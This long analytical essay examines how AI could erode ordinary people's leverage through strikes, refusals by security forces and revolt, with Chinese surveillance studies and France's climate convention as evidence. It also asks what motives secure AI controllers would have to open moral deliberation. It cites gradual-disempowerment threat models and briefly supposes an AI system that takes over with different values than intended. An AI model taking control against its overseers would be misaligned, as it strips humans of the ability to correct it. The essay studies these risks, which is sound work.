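Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, is more hopeful about rich democracies. He distinguishes "quasi-automation", in which AI replaces everyone except highly skilled workers, from full automation, in which the owners of capital receive all the income from production. Both increase inequality, which makes the rich less willing to accept elections. But people mind each extra pound of tax less as they get richer, and owners can easily move digital assets abroad if voters tax them too heavily. Boix counts 69 collapses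 of democracy between 1800 and 2007. Half happened in countries with an income per head below $2,500, and none in countries above $10,000. Elections also push politicians to deal with discontent early, for example by paying for retraining. He expects worse results in poor countries, which may lose their factories once cheap labour no longer attracts them, and in dictatorships, where rulers can ignore the people AI has harmed.

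Every rich democracy in that record needed its workers, so their survival is weak evidence about a democracy that doesn't. Boix himself explains that business accepted the welfare state partly because it needed healthy, educated employees, and he expects AI firms that hire few people to resist paying for the welfare state. Money may also weaken the elections he relies on. The richest 0.01 percent of American households gave 10 to 15 percent of contributions to federal campaigns until the early 1990s, but 40 percent in 2012. It is also unclear how mobile AI wealth will be, because a company can send a model across a border in minutes, but not the data centres and power stations that run it.

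### Strikes

A strike works when the employer can't easily replace the strikers. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, and supervisors and military controllers kept many flights running. AI could weaken strikes in the same way without putting most people out of work, because an employer only has to be able to switch to machines if a strike lasts too long.

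In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect unions to lose leverage for this reason. They also expect companies and students to stop investing in skills that machines seem likely to take over, which would hasten the change. For a time, the resulting shortage of trained people might instead give those who remained more bargaining power, since they would be harder to replace.

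Machines would end this leverage altogether only if they could repair one another and do the physical work that a country can't go without for a week, such as running its ports, power stations and hospitals. By late 2026 they were far from being able to do this. American dockworkers, whose employers still needed them, closed the East and Gulf coast ports for three days in October 2024, and their next contract restricted automation. Hollywood's screenwriters were also still needed, though AI can imitate their work more easily, and they won limits on its use after striking for nearly five months in 2023.

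Governments also need workers for the taxes they pay. Like Irwin and colleagues, Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state funded by taxes from AI, as some states are funded by oil, would have less reason to listen to its citizens. They also think that competition may push companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, until no group of people is really in charge. Ordinary people would then lose their leverage over the elite, but unlike in the case of a few secure controllers, the elite would lose control too.

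### Soldiers and police who refuse

A government can survive a long strike if its soldiers obey. In Petrograd in February 1917, soldiers who had fired on a crowd one day mutinied the next, and the Tsar abdicated within a week. The Greek generals who refused to attack Turkey in 1974 and the members of Pinochet's junta who denied him a state of emergency in 1988 could also thwart a ruler by refusing to cooperate.

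Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways security forces restrain a government. The government can't treat the forces, or the families and towns they come from, too badly, because the forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual officers and whole units may also refuse particular orders. AI systems would have no families in the crowd and, as long as the government could control them, would not build a following of their own or object on grounds of conscience. That condition matters because a ruler who replaced soldiers with machines would depend on the machines working as intended and on the people able to alter them, rather than on the soldiers' loyalty.

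Governments can already kill a crowd with existing technology, but they have sometimes lacked people willing to do it. Most rulers would also rather arrest the organisers and leave the city intact. To remove the threat of revolt, machines would therefore have to do ordinary police work, such as searching houses, guarding buildings and holding prisoners. Boix mentions a completely "robotized" police force as a future possibility, and no government is known to have had one by late 2026.

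Armies had automated more of their work. *Tearing at the Seams?*, a conference paper on AI and democratic decline (von Knebel, 2026), cites Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza as evidence that automated warfare is well under way. But Lavender picked out people as targets, and people still approved and carried out the strikes. Von Knebel doubts that drones will replace all military personnel soon, though the two sources he gives for this date from 2010 and 2014. The war in Ukraine is better evidence, because both armies have used drones in enormous numbers and have still had to recruit soldiers on a large scale.

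Even partial automation could make refusal less dangerous to a ruler. A ruler who needs 10,000 officers to hold a capital can't be selective about many of them, but if he needs only 200 people to direct machines, he can choose them for loyalty, pay them well and watch them closely. Each of the 200 would have more power to disrupt an operation than an ordinary officer does, but they would find it much harder to plan a refusal in secret.

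Von Knebel questions whether fear of revolt was ever the main reason for democracy. He points out that countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic, and that Libyans, who had about 15 guns per 100 people, needed NATO's air force to help remove Muammar al-Qaddafi. But guns are a poor measure of leverage, since strikes and mutinies have done more than private weapons to bring down governments. He also repeats the Earl Grey quotation that Osborne showed to be two separate statements joined together.

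He instead thinks elites extended the vote because they needed willing soldiers and educated workers. Automation would reduce both needs, so people could lose bargaining power even if few elites ever expected a revolution.

### What surveillance did in China

Governments had gone furthest in making it hard for people to organise in secret. China began doing this long before the current generation of AI, and two studies measured some of the effects of its earlier systems.

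In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) starts from the fact that people hide their opinions from a dictator. The dictator therefore can't tell the few committed opponents who might organise a protest from the many dissatisfied people who might join one. Arresting people indiscriminately tends to provoke everyone else, so he provides things that benefit the whole population, such as schools and welfare, to keep the moderately dissatisfied from joining a protest. A dictator who could identify the organisers would arrest them and spend less on the public.

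Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a police system that the central government approved in 2001. Its first phase linked local population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the police in his home district, who could stop him before he left. By 2005, about 40 prefectures (a level of government above the county) had finished this phase and some 280 had not.

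Xu compared how spending changed in counties with and without a finished system, using records from 1994 to 2007. This method removes any constant difference between the two groups, but it assumes that their spending would otherwise have changed in the same way. Counties with the system spent 11.6 percent more on public security. Counties that already relied heavily on repression might have installed it sooner, so Xu also estimated the increase after accounting for earlier spending. That estimate was 3.6 percent, which he treats as a lower bound.

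The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts, in three waves that finished between 2008 and 2012. Each of these places arrested about 0.1 more political activists per year than other counties did, compared with an average of 0.13 across all counties. That is a large proportional increase, but it amounts to about one extra arrest per county every ten years. Most of the recorded arrests were for offences involved in organising, such as forming associations, speaking out and spreading information.

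Xu also found that the project reduced welfare and agricultural spending and the provision of other public goods. This is unusually direct evidence for the argument about AI, because officials gave the public less once they could watch their opponents more closely, even though people could still protest. Part of the reduction has a simpler explanation, because Xu compared counties with similar total budgets, and a county that spends more on police has less left for everything else.

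By 2017 the counties with the new cameras were arresting no more activists than the others. Xu suggests that the police may already have caught most dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide. These explanations have opposite implications for how long surveillance works, and his data can't distinguish them.

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition. They used news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies. About 28,000 of the purchases were for public security. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province required a system that covered at least 30 million people.

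Security agencies bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after local unrest. Some other local change might have caused both, so the researchers also examined unrest attributable to the weather, which affects whether people gather outdoors but has no obvious connection with police purchasing. That unrest led to a similar increase. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. Those that had acquired more AI later hired fewer police officers, and a larger share of the new staff worked at desks. Facial recognition therefore reduced the number of officers whose obedience the government needed, as well as making protesters easier to identify.

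Beraja and colleagues also used the weather to test whether the technology reduced unrest. Weather that usually encourages unrest produced less of it in prefectures that had already built up more facial-recognition capacity for public security. Similar technology used by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so greater wealth or modernity is unlikely to explain the result.

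Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests. The rest were demands and threats, including threats to boycott, so the study is better evidence about everyday discontent than about revolution. The researchers also relied on press reports, which may miss some protests because police who can identify protesters may be able to stop the news from spreading. The researchers do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

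Chinese companies were producing about 49 percent more software two years after winning their first contract from a security agency in a place with recent unrest, some of it for commercial customers. Such a contract also made a company three times as likely to begin exporting, so other governments could buy tools that had been improved while helping to control unrest in China.

### The limits of watching people

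Someone still has to act on what the cameras record. Han Zhang, a researcher affiliated with the Population Studies and Training Center, stresses that information alone does not prevent protest, according to the centre's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). Dictators have relied on local police and neighbourhood workers to visit suspects and patrol the streets, but have had few ways to check whether they did. Quiet neglect of this work may be the most common way of refusing to serve, and it becomes harder if a government can track its own agents with the same technology.

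Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules because they watch themselves and one another. The effect weakens over time as people get used to surveillance and get a better idea of what they can get away with. This need not help them revolt, since a person who has learned that the police ignore small offences may still expect them to punish a large one.

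Surveillance can even encourage opposition. In the theoretical model in Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent*, citizens expect a well-informed government to repress more, so surveillance can frighten them into silence. But if they also have public sources of information, surveillance gives them a chance to coordinate and can make them more willing to act.

Surveillance may do more to prevent reform by improving rulers' judgement. Treisman found that mistakes contributed to most democratizations, and that many of those mistakes came from not knowing what people thought. Pinochet might never have held his plebiscite if he had known he would lose. Boix notes that a dictator can't tell sincere supporters from people who will desert him at the first opportunity, and better data could help him do so. But he would still have to believe unwelcome findings, and officials who are afraid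 to tell him the truth may also be afraid to show him the findings.

To end mass protest, a government would have to stop nearly every crowd from forming or be able to disperse any that did. China had not achieved this in November 2022, when a deadly fire in Ürümqi set off protests against Covid restrictions in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Police used phone data to find participants. The government still abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks, though it gave up no power. Elsewhere, protesters forced out Bangladesh's prime minister in August 2024, after the army declined to keep suppressing them, and Nepal's in September 2025.

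### Changing what people want

An elite would not need to suppress a revolt if it could persuade people not to want one. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for each decision and can pay to change public opinion. Large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones. The elite also doesn't know which policy it will want in the future, which affects what it does now.

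Suppose 70 percent of the public supports a policy the elite wants this year, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite next year. If it does, it will have to lower support by 20 points to reach an even split, which in the model is enough for it to get its way. If the cost is the square of the number of points moved, waiting until next year would cost 400 if the elite changes its mind and nothing if it doesn't, for an average of 200. Lowering support by about 7 points now, and by the other 13 only if necessary, reduces the average cost to about 133. The elite therefore weakens support for a policy it currently favours. It wants the public divided because a small push in either direction will then produce a majority.

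Kunievsky expects AI to make persuasion cheaper, which would let a single elite divide the public faster. If two rival elites take turns in power, the one in office may instead prefer to build a majority large enough to be expensive to reverse, because the next government could easily win over an evenly divided public. Competition can make the public more united or more divided, depending on the costs of persuasion and where opinion starts.

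The model is about elections, but it also bears on revolt. A divided public is less likely to act together, and people whose preferences the elite has shaped may see no reason to act. They could still vote, and even join open discussions about the future, while having little independent influence on the outcome. However, Kunievsky assumes that persuasion works and asks how an elite would use it. He doesn't show that any government can change opinion this precisely, or that people who have just lost their jobs would believe what it told them.

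### Resistance before the leverage is gone

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues treat the public as onlookers. People form opinions about a technology before it has its full effect, and they organise around them. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, as the Swing rioters did in 1830. Jedlička expects AI to divide societies between people who depend on it for their living and people it has displaced. Many of the displaced would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI might cause a social upheaval before the AI arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

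He is right that a smooth decline is unlikely. People had already responded to AI with strikes, hunger strikes and attempts to spoil the data that companies use to train their models, though he accepts that these protests were too small to halt its spread. The Luddites and the Swing rioters, whom he cites as historical examples, organised widely and frightened the authorities, but the government put both movements down with hangings and transportation to Australia, and industry kept mechanising. Displaced workers have more time and more reason to protest, but they can no longer strike.

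Jedlička's objection is therefore stronger for the years when AI is spreading than for the time after it has replaced most workers. Resistance in those years could change who controls the systems, slow their use by the police or win lasting institutions. He also expects countries to differ, because Europe, China and the United States have different laws and welfare systems. The threat of revolt could disappear in one country but survive in another, and news of a successful revolt abroad might still worry rulers, as it did in nineteenth-century Europe.

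Organisers can also use AI to translate leaflets, plan logistics and learn how to avoid surveillance. Anyone with suitable hardware can download some models and run them without a company monitoring the conversation. In Nepal in 2025, young protesters used Discord, an online chat service, to organise and then to debate who should lead an interim government. But Boix found little evidence in research up to 2021 that digital technology had helped opposition movements democratise dictatorships, and he expects AI to mostly favour those already in power. Governments can compel companies to hand over data or shut down a network, and organisers have to reach strangers, some of whom may be informers.

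Von Knebel discusses a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available to groups outside government within two decades. An elite might then have to appease people who could attack it cheaply. A threat would remain, but any small group with drones could pose it, with or without public support. Rulers would have as much reason to increase surveillance as to share power, and frightened citizens might support the surveillance.

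### Rivals and insiders

The controllers would also have to agree among themselves. As long as several companies and governments have comparable AI systems, a ruler who uses them against a crowd may face a rival, or a faction inside the country, that helps the crowd, for example by supplying secure communications or sheltering its leaders. Divided control therefore makes it harder to suppress people completely. But competition can also work against the public, because Kulveit and colleagues expect states to automate their armies and administrations sooner if they fear falling behind. That may shorten the time in which anyone needs the public.

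The people who build AI have more leverage than most, because they are hard to replace. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, the company decided not to renew it. The OpenAI employees used their leverage to restore an executive, which shows that insiders' interests need not match the public's.

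In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Companies later made pledges about safety, but the timing is not evidence that the letter caused them. Signing a letter also risks much less than stopping work, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many people would strike. The letter does show that employees of rival companies could act together in public. These employees would be well placed to notice a plan to use AI systems against the population, and to warn others.

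Their leverage may not last, because AI research is among the work that companies are trying hardest to automate. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and the exact figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the estimate is roughly right, people still led most of the work, but their share had fallen by about a quarter in six months. Researchers who wanted to refuse something would have more power to do so now than after the systems could continue without them.

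Some staff could still matter even if AI did nearly all the research, because someone would have to maintain the controls on the systems. But they would be few, and the controllers could choose them.

### A weaker threat, a rarer threat and no threat

AI could reduce the threat of revolt without ending it, and the effect on reform would depend on how it did so. In Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model, the threat is weaker if people would gain less by revolting or be less likely to win. Armed machines would weaken it. In the worked example, if revolt is possible in one period out of five and certain to succeed, occasional payments can't prevent it and the elite has to offer the vote. If the chance of success falls to 80 percent, and rebels who fail lose everything, the payments are enough. At 70 percent, the elite doesn't need to concede anything.

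Surveillance may instead make the threat rarer, stopping most movements from forming but leaving the few that escape it as dangerous as before. The elite can then go longer without making concessions, as Chinese counties seem to have done when they cut public goods. But when a threat does appear, people have even less reason to trust a promise of future payments, so they will settle only for lasting power. By this reasoning, surveillance would delay reform but make it more substantial.

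That prediction depends on the model leaving out repression. In Boix's earlier theory, an elite shares power only if it would lose less by sharing than by repressing people, and AI is likely to reduce what it would lose through repression. An elite with surveillance and obedient machines could therefore face threats that were both rare and easy to defeat. By late 2026 some countries had the surveillance, but none had machines that could replace most police and soldiers.

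In the 2000 model, the elite never has to concede anything if people can never revolt, or if revolting would always leave them worse off. Either condition is hard to maintain for controllers who expect to rule for a long time. Even a 1 percent annual chance of a revolt they could not defeat would make one very likely within three centuries. To be safe for that long, they would have to keep reducing the risk and keep trusting both the machines and the few people who could change them.

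## What motives remain for opening deliberation

Suppose the controllers have dealt with all of these dangers. Their machines obey them, nobody outside can hurt them, and they expect this to last. Whether they would still let others reconsider the values that guide the future depends on how much they would give up by doing so and what they might want in return.

### How much authority a deliberation has

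How much the controllers lose depends mostly on what happens to the participants' conclusions. In advisory deliberation, the controllers choose the questions and may ignore the answers. In agenda-setting deliberation, the participants choose their own questions and publish their conclusions, and the controllers must reply publicly but may reject them. In binding deliberation, the conclusions take effect even if the controllers object.

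Only binding deliberation shares power fully, as the vote did where it brought control over taxes. Advisory deliberation is closer to a Chartist petition, which the Commons could decline to hear. Agenda-setting deliberation gives participants some influence because explaining a refusal can embarrass rulers, though some are not easily embarrassed.

Suppose the controllers see a 30 percent chance that the participants will reject their plans, and would lose half of what they care about if the rejection took effect. Their expected loss from binding deliberation is then 15 percent, the same share that a rich person loses under democracy in the worked example of Acemoglu and Robinson's model. If an agenda-setting process had a one-in-five chance of making them give way to a rejection, their expected loss would be 3 percent. They would expect to lose nothing from an advisory process that they meant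 to ignore.

The participants' influence shrinks at the same rate, because it also depends on the chance that their verdict takes effect. Controllers therefore need hardly any motive to hold a deliberation that changes nothing, but a strong motive to hold one that could overrule them.

Persuasion is an exception, because if the participants change the controllers' minds, the controllers will act differently and won't regard the change as a loss. Even advisory deliberation can change their minds if they listen.

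### France's climate convention

In November 2018 a planned rise in the carbon tax helped set off the Yellow Vest protests, in which people occupied roundabouts across France. President Emmanuel Macron's response included the Citizens' Convention for Climate, an assembly of 150 randomly chosen citizens. Their task was to find fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40 percent below the 1990 level by 2030. Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to Parliament or straight into regulations.

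The citizens met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey et al., 2022) puts the total cost at €6.7 million. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) notes that the French assembly's budget was nearly ten times that of the British climate assembly, which existed only to inform politicians.

The French convention was an agenda-setting process, though the organisers set part of the agenda. They divided the work into five themes, such as housing and transport, which left out most questions about energy supply, including nuclear power. But the citizens asked for an extra session and got it. They also took the carbon tax off the agenda, although many of the experts who addressed them favoured one.

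In June 2020 the citizens submitted 149 proposals. A week later Macron accepted all but three. He said that a proposed 4 percent tax on dividends would make France less competitive, and that a proposed new preamble to the constitution might place nature above people's liberties. He also refused to lower the motorway speed limit, because an earlier speed limit had helped to provoke the Yellow Vests.

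Ministers, lobbyists and Parliament then reworked the proposals he had accepted. For example, the citizens wanted to ban domestic flights on routes a train could cover in four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half.

Estimates of how many of the French climate convention's proposals survived vary widely. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) counts the proposals that the government had accepted when it sent its climate bill to Parliament. The consultancy Carbone 4 found that 18 of the 149 proposals had been adopted unchanged and 26 had been dropped. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) examines the results over a longer period.

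| Count | Adopted unchanged | Adopted in part or modified | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courant | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Carbone 4 | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | 20% | 51% | 29% |

Much of the disagreement is probably about how far a proposal can change and still count as adopted. Even by the most generous count, only a fifth of the proposals survived intact, whereas Macron had promised to support 98 percent of them. When the citizens met again in February 2021 to grade the government's response, they gave it between 2 and 3 out of 10. Giraudet and colleagues suspect that some were protesting, since about 20 of them gave zero regardless of what had happened to a measure.

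The government preferred proposals for incentives to proposals for regulations, and responded better to detailed ones, according to Averchenkova and colleagues. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) followed 571 proposals from local consultations in three Spanish regions. Councils were more likely to carry out those that cost little, fitted existing policy and had support inside the council. The size and wealth of the town made no difference. National climate assemblies have also had limited influence so far, according to *Using citizens’ assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from the British research centre CAST.

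Controllers who chose in this way would adopt the proposals that suited their values and drop the ones that challenged them. A long reflection would then fail at its main task of finding out whether those values are wrong.

The French convention still had some effect. Averchenkova and colleagues found that several of its recommendations had not been part of the established political debate before it met. Secure controllers might be harder to influence than Macron, who faced an election in 2022 and whose citizens could criticise him in the press. But lobbying and Parliament caused some of the dilution, whereas a single controller who liked a proposal could carry it out at once. Macron called the convention after months of protest, so it is not an example of an unthreatened ruler choosing to listen.

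Giraudet and colleagues recommend that sponsors decide in advance how they will follow up an assembly's proposals. British Columbia did so before its 2004 citizens' assembly, promising a referendum if the assembly recommended a new voting system. The government also required 60 percent of voters to approve. In 2005, 57.7 percent did, so the old system stayed. Ireland had held three referendums following citizens' assemblies by 2020, and voters agreed with the assembly in two.

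These governments gave up more control than Macron did, but they answered to courts and voters, so they could not easily have ignored a clear result. Controllers with decisive power could ignore one, just as they could break a pledge to hold a long reflection. Deliberation could bind them only if they first gave up some of that power. The history of the franchise is a better guide to giving up power in this way than to agenda-setting deliberation, which governments have granted more readily because they could dilute the results.

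### Which of the old motives survive

Elites that did not fear revolt have shared power for several reasons. Some of these reasons would disappear if one controller held decisive power, but might survive if that power were split among several rivals.

| Motive | One controller | Several rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry within the elite | No, unless the controller's own circle splits | Yes, if outsiders can tip the balance or help settle a dispute |
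| Need for soldiers | No, once machines do the fighting | No, once machines do the fighting |
| Need for investment and skill | No, once AI supplies both | Only for outsiders who own something scarce |
| Confidence of winning | Weakly, since there is no danger to escape | Yes, for a rival whose values are popular |
| Conviction | Yes, but only the controller's own | Yes, and one convinced rival might open part of the future |
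| Mistake | Rarely, since the controller can usually undo it | Sometimes, since rivals can exploit it |

The need for other people's work has been the most dependable of these motives. Wages have made up about 60 percent of American national income for more than a century, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies have served people fairly well because they relied on human labour. In Langtry's model, an elite has a reason to make outsiders secure enough to invest, but that reason disappears once AI does the work.

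Outsiders would still know things about their own lives that the controllers didn't. The French government misjudged how people who depended on their cars would react to a higher carbon tax, and an assembly that included truck drivers and farmers might have warned it. But controllers could get this kind of knowledge from surveys, or from AI systems that predicted people's reactions, without giving anyone a say.

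Rivalry led British politicians to extend the vote in 1867 because voters decided which party governed. Companies and states that compete over AI don't win by collecting votes, so outsiders have less to offer them. Outsiders could still be useful as a neutral party. Suppose three rivals are equally likely to win a struggle in which the winner takes everything, so each can expect a third of what it wants. If an open deliberation would give each of them 40 percent, all three should prefer it to the struggle. But if dividing everything among themselves would give each of them 45 percent, they would exclude the outsiders. Rivalry therefore leads to open deliberation only when the rivals can't agree on a division or can't trust one another to keep to it.

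Taiwan's ruling party expected to win the elections it held, but it held them because dictatorship was becoming riskier. A controller who can't be overthrown doesn't have that reason. A controller with rivals might propose a worldwide vote on some question because it expected most people to take its side. Its rivals would have reason to refuse if they expected to lose.

Of these motives, AI affects conviction least, because conviction never depended on what other people could supply. But AI changes whose convictions matter. British ministers had to bargain with campaigners against slavery who had votes to trade, whereas a single controller would not have to bargain with such people. If there were five controllers, each with an independent 10 percent chance of caring enough to open deliberation, the chance that at least one did would be 41 percent. Conviction can also be a reason to keep deliberation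 closed, since a controller who is certain of a religion or an ideology may see open debate as a way for error to spread.

Mistakes contributed to most of the democratizations that Treisman studied, but usually because someone could take advantage of them. Pinochet could not cancel an inconvenient vote, but a controller whose machines obeyed could. A mistake about a successor, such as Franco's choice of Juan Carlos, is harder to correct because the person who made it is gone. A controller might make the same kind of mistake with an heir, or with an AI system that took over and turned out to have different values.

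Controllers may also want legitimacy, the belief among other people that they have a right to rule, even if they no longer need anyone's obedience. They may be unsure whether their values are right and want help finding out.

### Whether security makes openness cheaper

Controllers who could not be overthrown would have one less motive for sharing power, but also one less reason to refuse. Elites have often resisted small reforms because they feared these would lead to larger ones, as they did in Poland in 1989. Secure controllers would not have to worry about this, and could let people debate, publish and complain freely.

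Suppose a controller values keeping everything at 100 and satisfying a mild curiosity about what an open debate would produce at 2. If the debate has a 5 percent chance of ending in the controller's overthrow, the expected loss is 5, so the controller refuses. If overthrow is impossible, that expected loss disappears and curiosity is reason enough to allow the debate. A secure elite might therefore act on motives that were too weak to persuade elites who feared overthrow, and a list of the motives that persuaded elites in the past may leave these out.

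A controller who had everything she wanted on Earth and no plans for the rest of the universe would lose nothing by letting everyone else debate what to do with it, even if the result were binding. Kindness or boredom would be enough to make her agree.

Suppose she also owns billions of digital workers, conscious AI systems designed to enjoy serving her. A wide deliberation might conclude that creating such beings is wrong. She is still perfectly secure, and an advisory deliberation couldn't take her workers away. But it could make her life less pleasant, because people would keep telling her she was a slave owner and she might come to believe them.

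Security makes it less risky for a ruler to listen to other people, but it doesn't reduce what she could lose by letting them make a binding decision. They could decide to free the workers, and the decision would be binding only if she couldn't refuse it.

A secure controller might instead agree to be bound on every subject except her own household. This would leave almost the whole universe open to deliberation if her household needed only one star system, but nothing if she wanted every galaxy to be run like her household. How much she would be willing to open therefore depends on whether any limited share would be enough for her.

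An elite could also lose more wealth from a binding vote after full automation than it would today, since voters without work would have more reason to demand redistribution. Protection against revolt would not prevent this, because the elite would lose its wealth under rules it had accepted.

Abundance could make the loss easier to bear. If AI made an owner's income a thousand times larger and voters took 90 percent of it, the owner would still have a hundred times their original income. An owner who cared about comfort could easily accept this. But one who cared about being richer than everyone else, or about deciding what the whole economy was for, would have more reason to resist than a Victorian landowner did.

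### What powerful people might want from reflection

*Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines whether people with power would try to find out what is good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that a global dictator with excellent advice would discover what was best and do it, although a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought that even a global dictatorship might turn out well for this reason.

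Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish between wanting to do whatever is best and wanting some particular thing that one believes to be best. Someone with the second motive might devote a fortune to helping the poor, but would carry on even after learning that something else would do more good. Only someone who wants to do whatever is best has much reason to look for arguments against their own values, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that few people are like this. They expect most people to find the idea of such reflection confusing, to assume that it would not change their minds, or to dislike the person it would turn them into. For example, even if you suspected that after ages of moral reflection you would no longer put your partner's interests ahead of a stranger's, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

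Better advice would not necessarily change this. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their aims rather than whether those aims are mistaken. Controllers could use AI systems in the same way.

These are suspicions about people in general, and controllers may be unusual. Those who have spent years thinking about the future of AI may be more interested in moral philosophy than most people, but if they won a contest for decisive power, they may also be more interested in keeping it.

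Great wealth might make controllers more generous. People's selfish wants tend to run out sooner than their altruistic ones, so people with almost unlimited resources might spend most of them on others even if they care about others only a little. Forethought accepts that this argument has some force but doubts it has much. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6 percent of that income. The comparison is rough, because some billionaires plan to leave their money to charity when they die. Some selfish wants may also never run out, such as a controller's desire for ever more copies of himself or for more galaxies than his rival has.

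Generosity is also different from openness. A controller could give away nearly everything and still decide alone what the gifts were for, as many philanthropists do. Controllers could therefore use their wealth to make other people's lives much better without giving them any say over values.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that reflection would bring people together. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, most people may find them strange and unwelcome and prefer not to learn them. If there are no such truths, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. A controller might then see open deliberation as a way to replace his values with other people's. But other people would have an equally good reason to want to take part, because his private reflection could not substitute for theirs.

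In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in trade between people with different values. For example, one group might want a comfortable, familiar society and another might want as much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs. If the first group took the Milky Way and the second took every other galaxy it could reach, both could get nearly everything they wanted. Such trades work best when people with many different values hold some power. Moorhouse and MacAskill count concentrated power as an obstacle because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right values.

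Trade doesn't require anyone to open deliberation, however. The traders can keep their values, and people who own nothing have nothing to offer, so they would depend on a controller who cared about including them. Such a controller might offer the others more of the distant galaxies if they let everyone on Earth help decide Earth's future. The offer could succeed if the others cared more about the galaxies than about Earth. This is one of the more plausible ways for a single convinced controller to make a difference, but it requires several controllers, one of whom must want openness enough to give up some of the galaxies for it.

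A well-meaning controller might still hesitate to include everyone. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that bargaining allows extortion. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care hand over resources. Even if people carried out only a few such threats, the harm might outweigh a great deal of good. They also point out that a majority could ban something a minority values highly, even though allowing it would do the majority little harm. These dangers are reasons to limit what participants can do to one another, but a controller could also use them as an excuse to keep the decision private.

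### Who would convene a long reflection

Ord and MacAskill originally said much more about what a long reflection should achieve than about who would start it. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, has since proposed a global convention, hosted by the United States, on how to govern very rapid progress in AI. Once a panel of experts confirmed that AI had crossed an agreed threshold, defined by technical benchmarks, the United States would pause development of its most advanced AI for a month and convene the convention. MacAskill wants the threshold to come before AI causes a catastrophe, but late enough for the participants to use advanced AI in their deliberations.

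A month might be enough for the convention to agree on a few urgent rules, such as who may command automated armies or claim resources in space. It could not complete the centuries of reflection that MacAskill and Ord have in mind, but it could set rules for a longer process. If governments chose the delegates, the convention would open deliberation to other states but not necessarily to their citizens.

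The timing gives the United States motives that secure controllers would lack. It would still have rivals, depend on its own citizens and be unsure of winning. But these motives would weaken if it pulled ahead. A government that believed it had a 60 percent chance of getting everything it wanted by continuing to race, and a 40 percent chance of getting nothing, would gain from a convention only if it expected to get more than 60 percent of what it wanted there. If its chance of winning rose to 90 percent, other countries would have to concede nearly everything to make a convention worthwhile for it.
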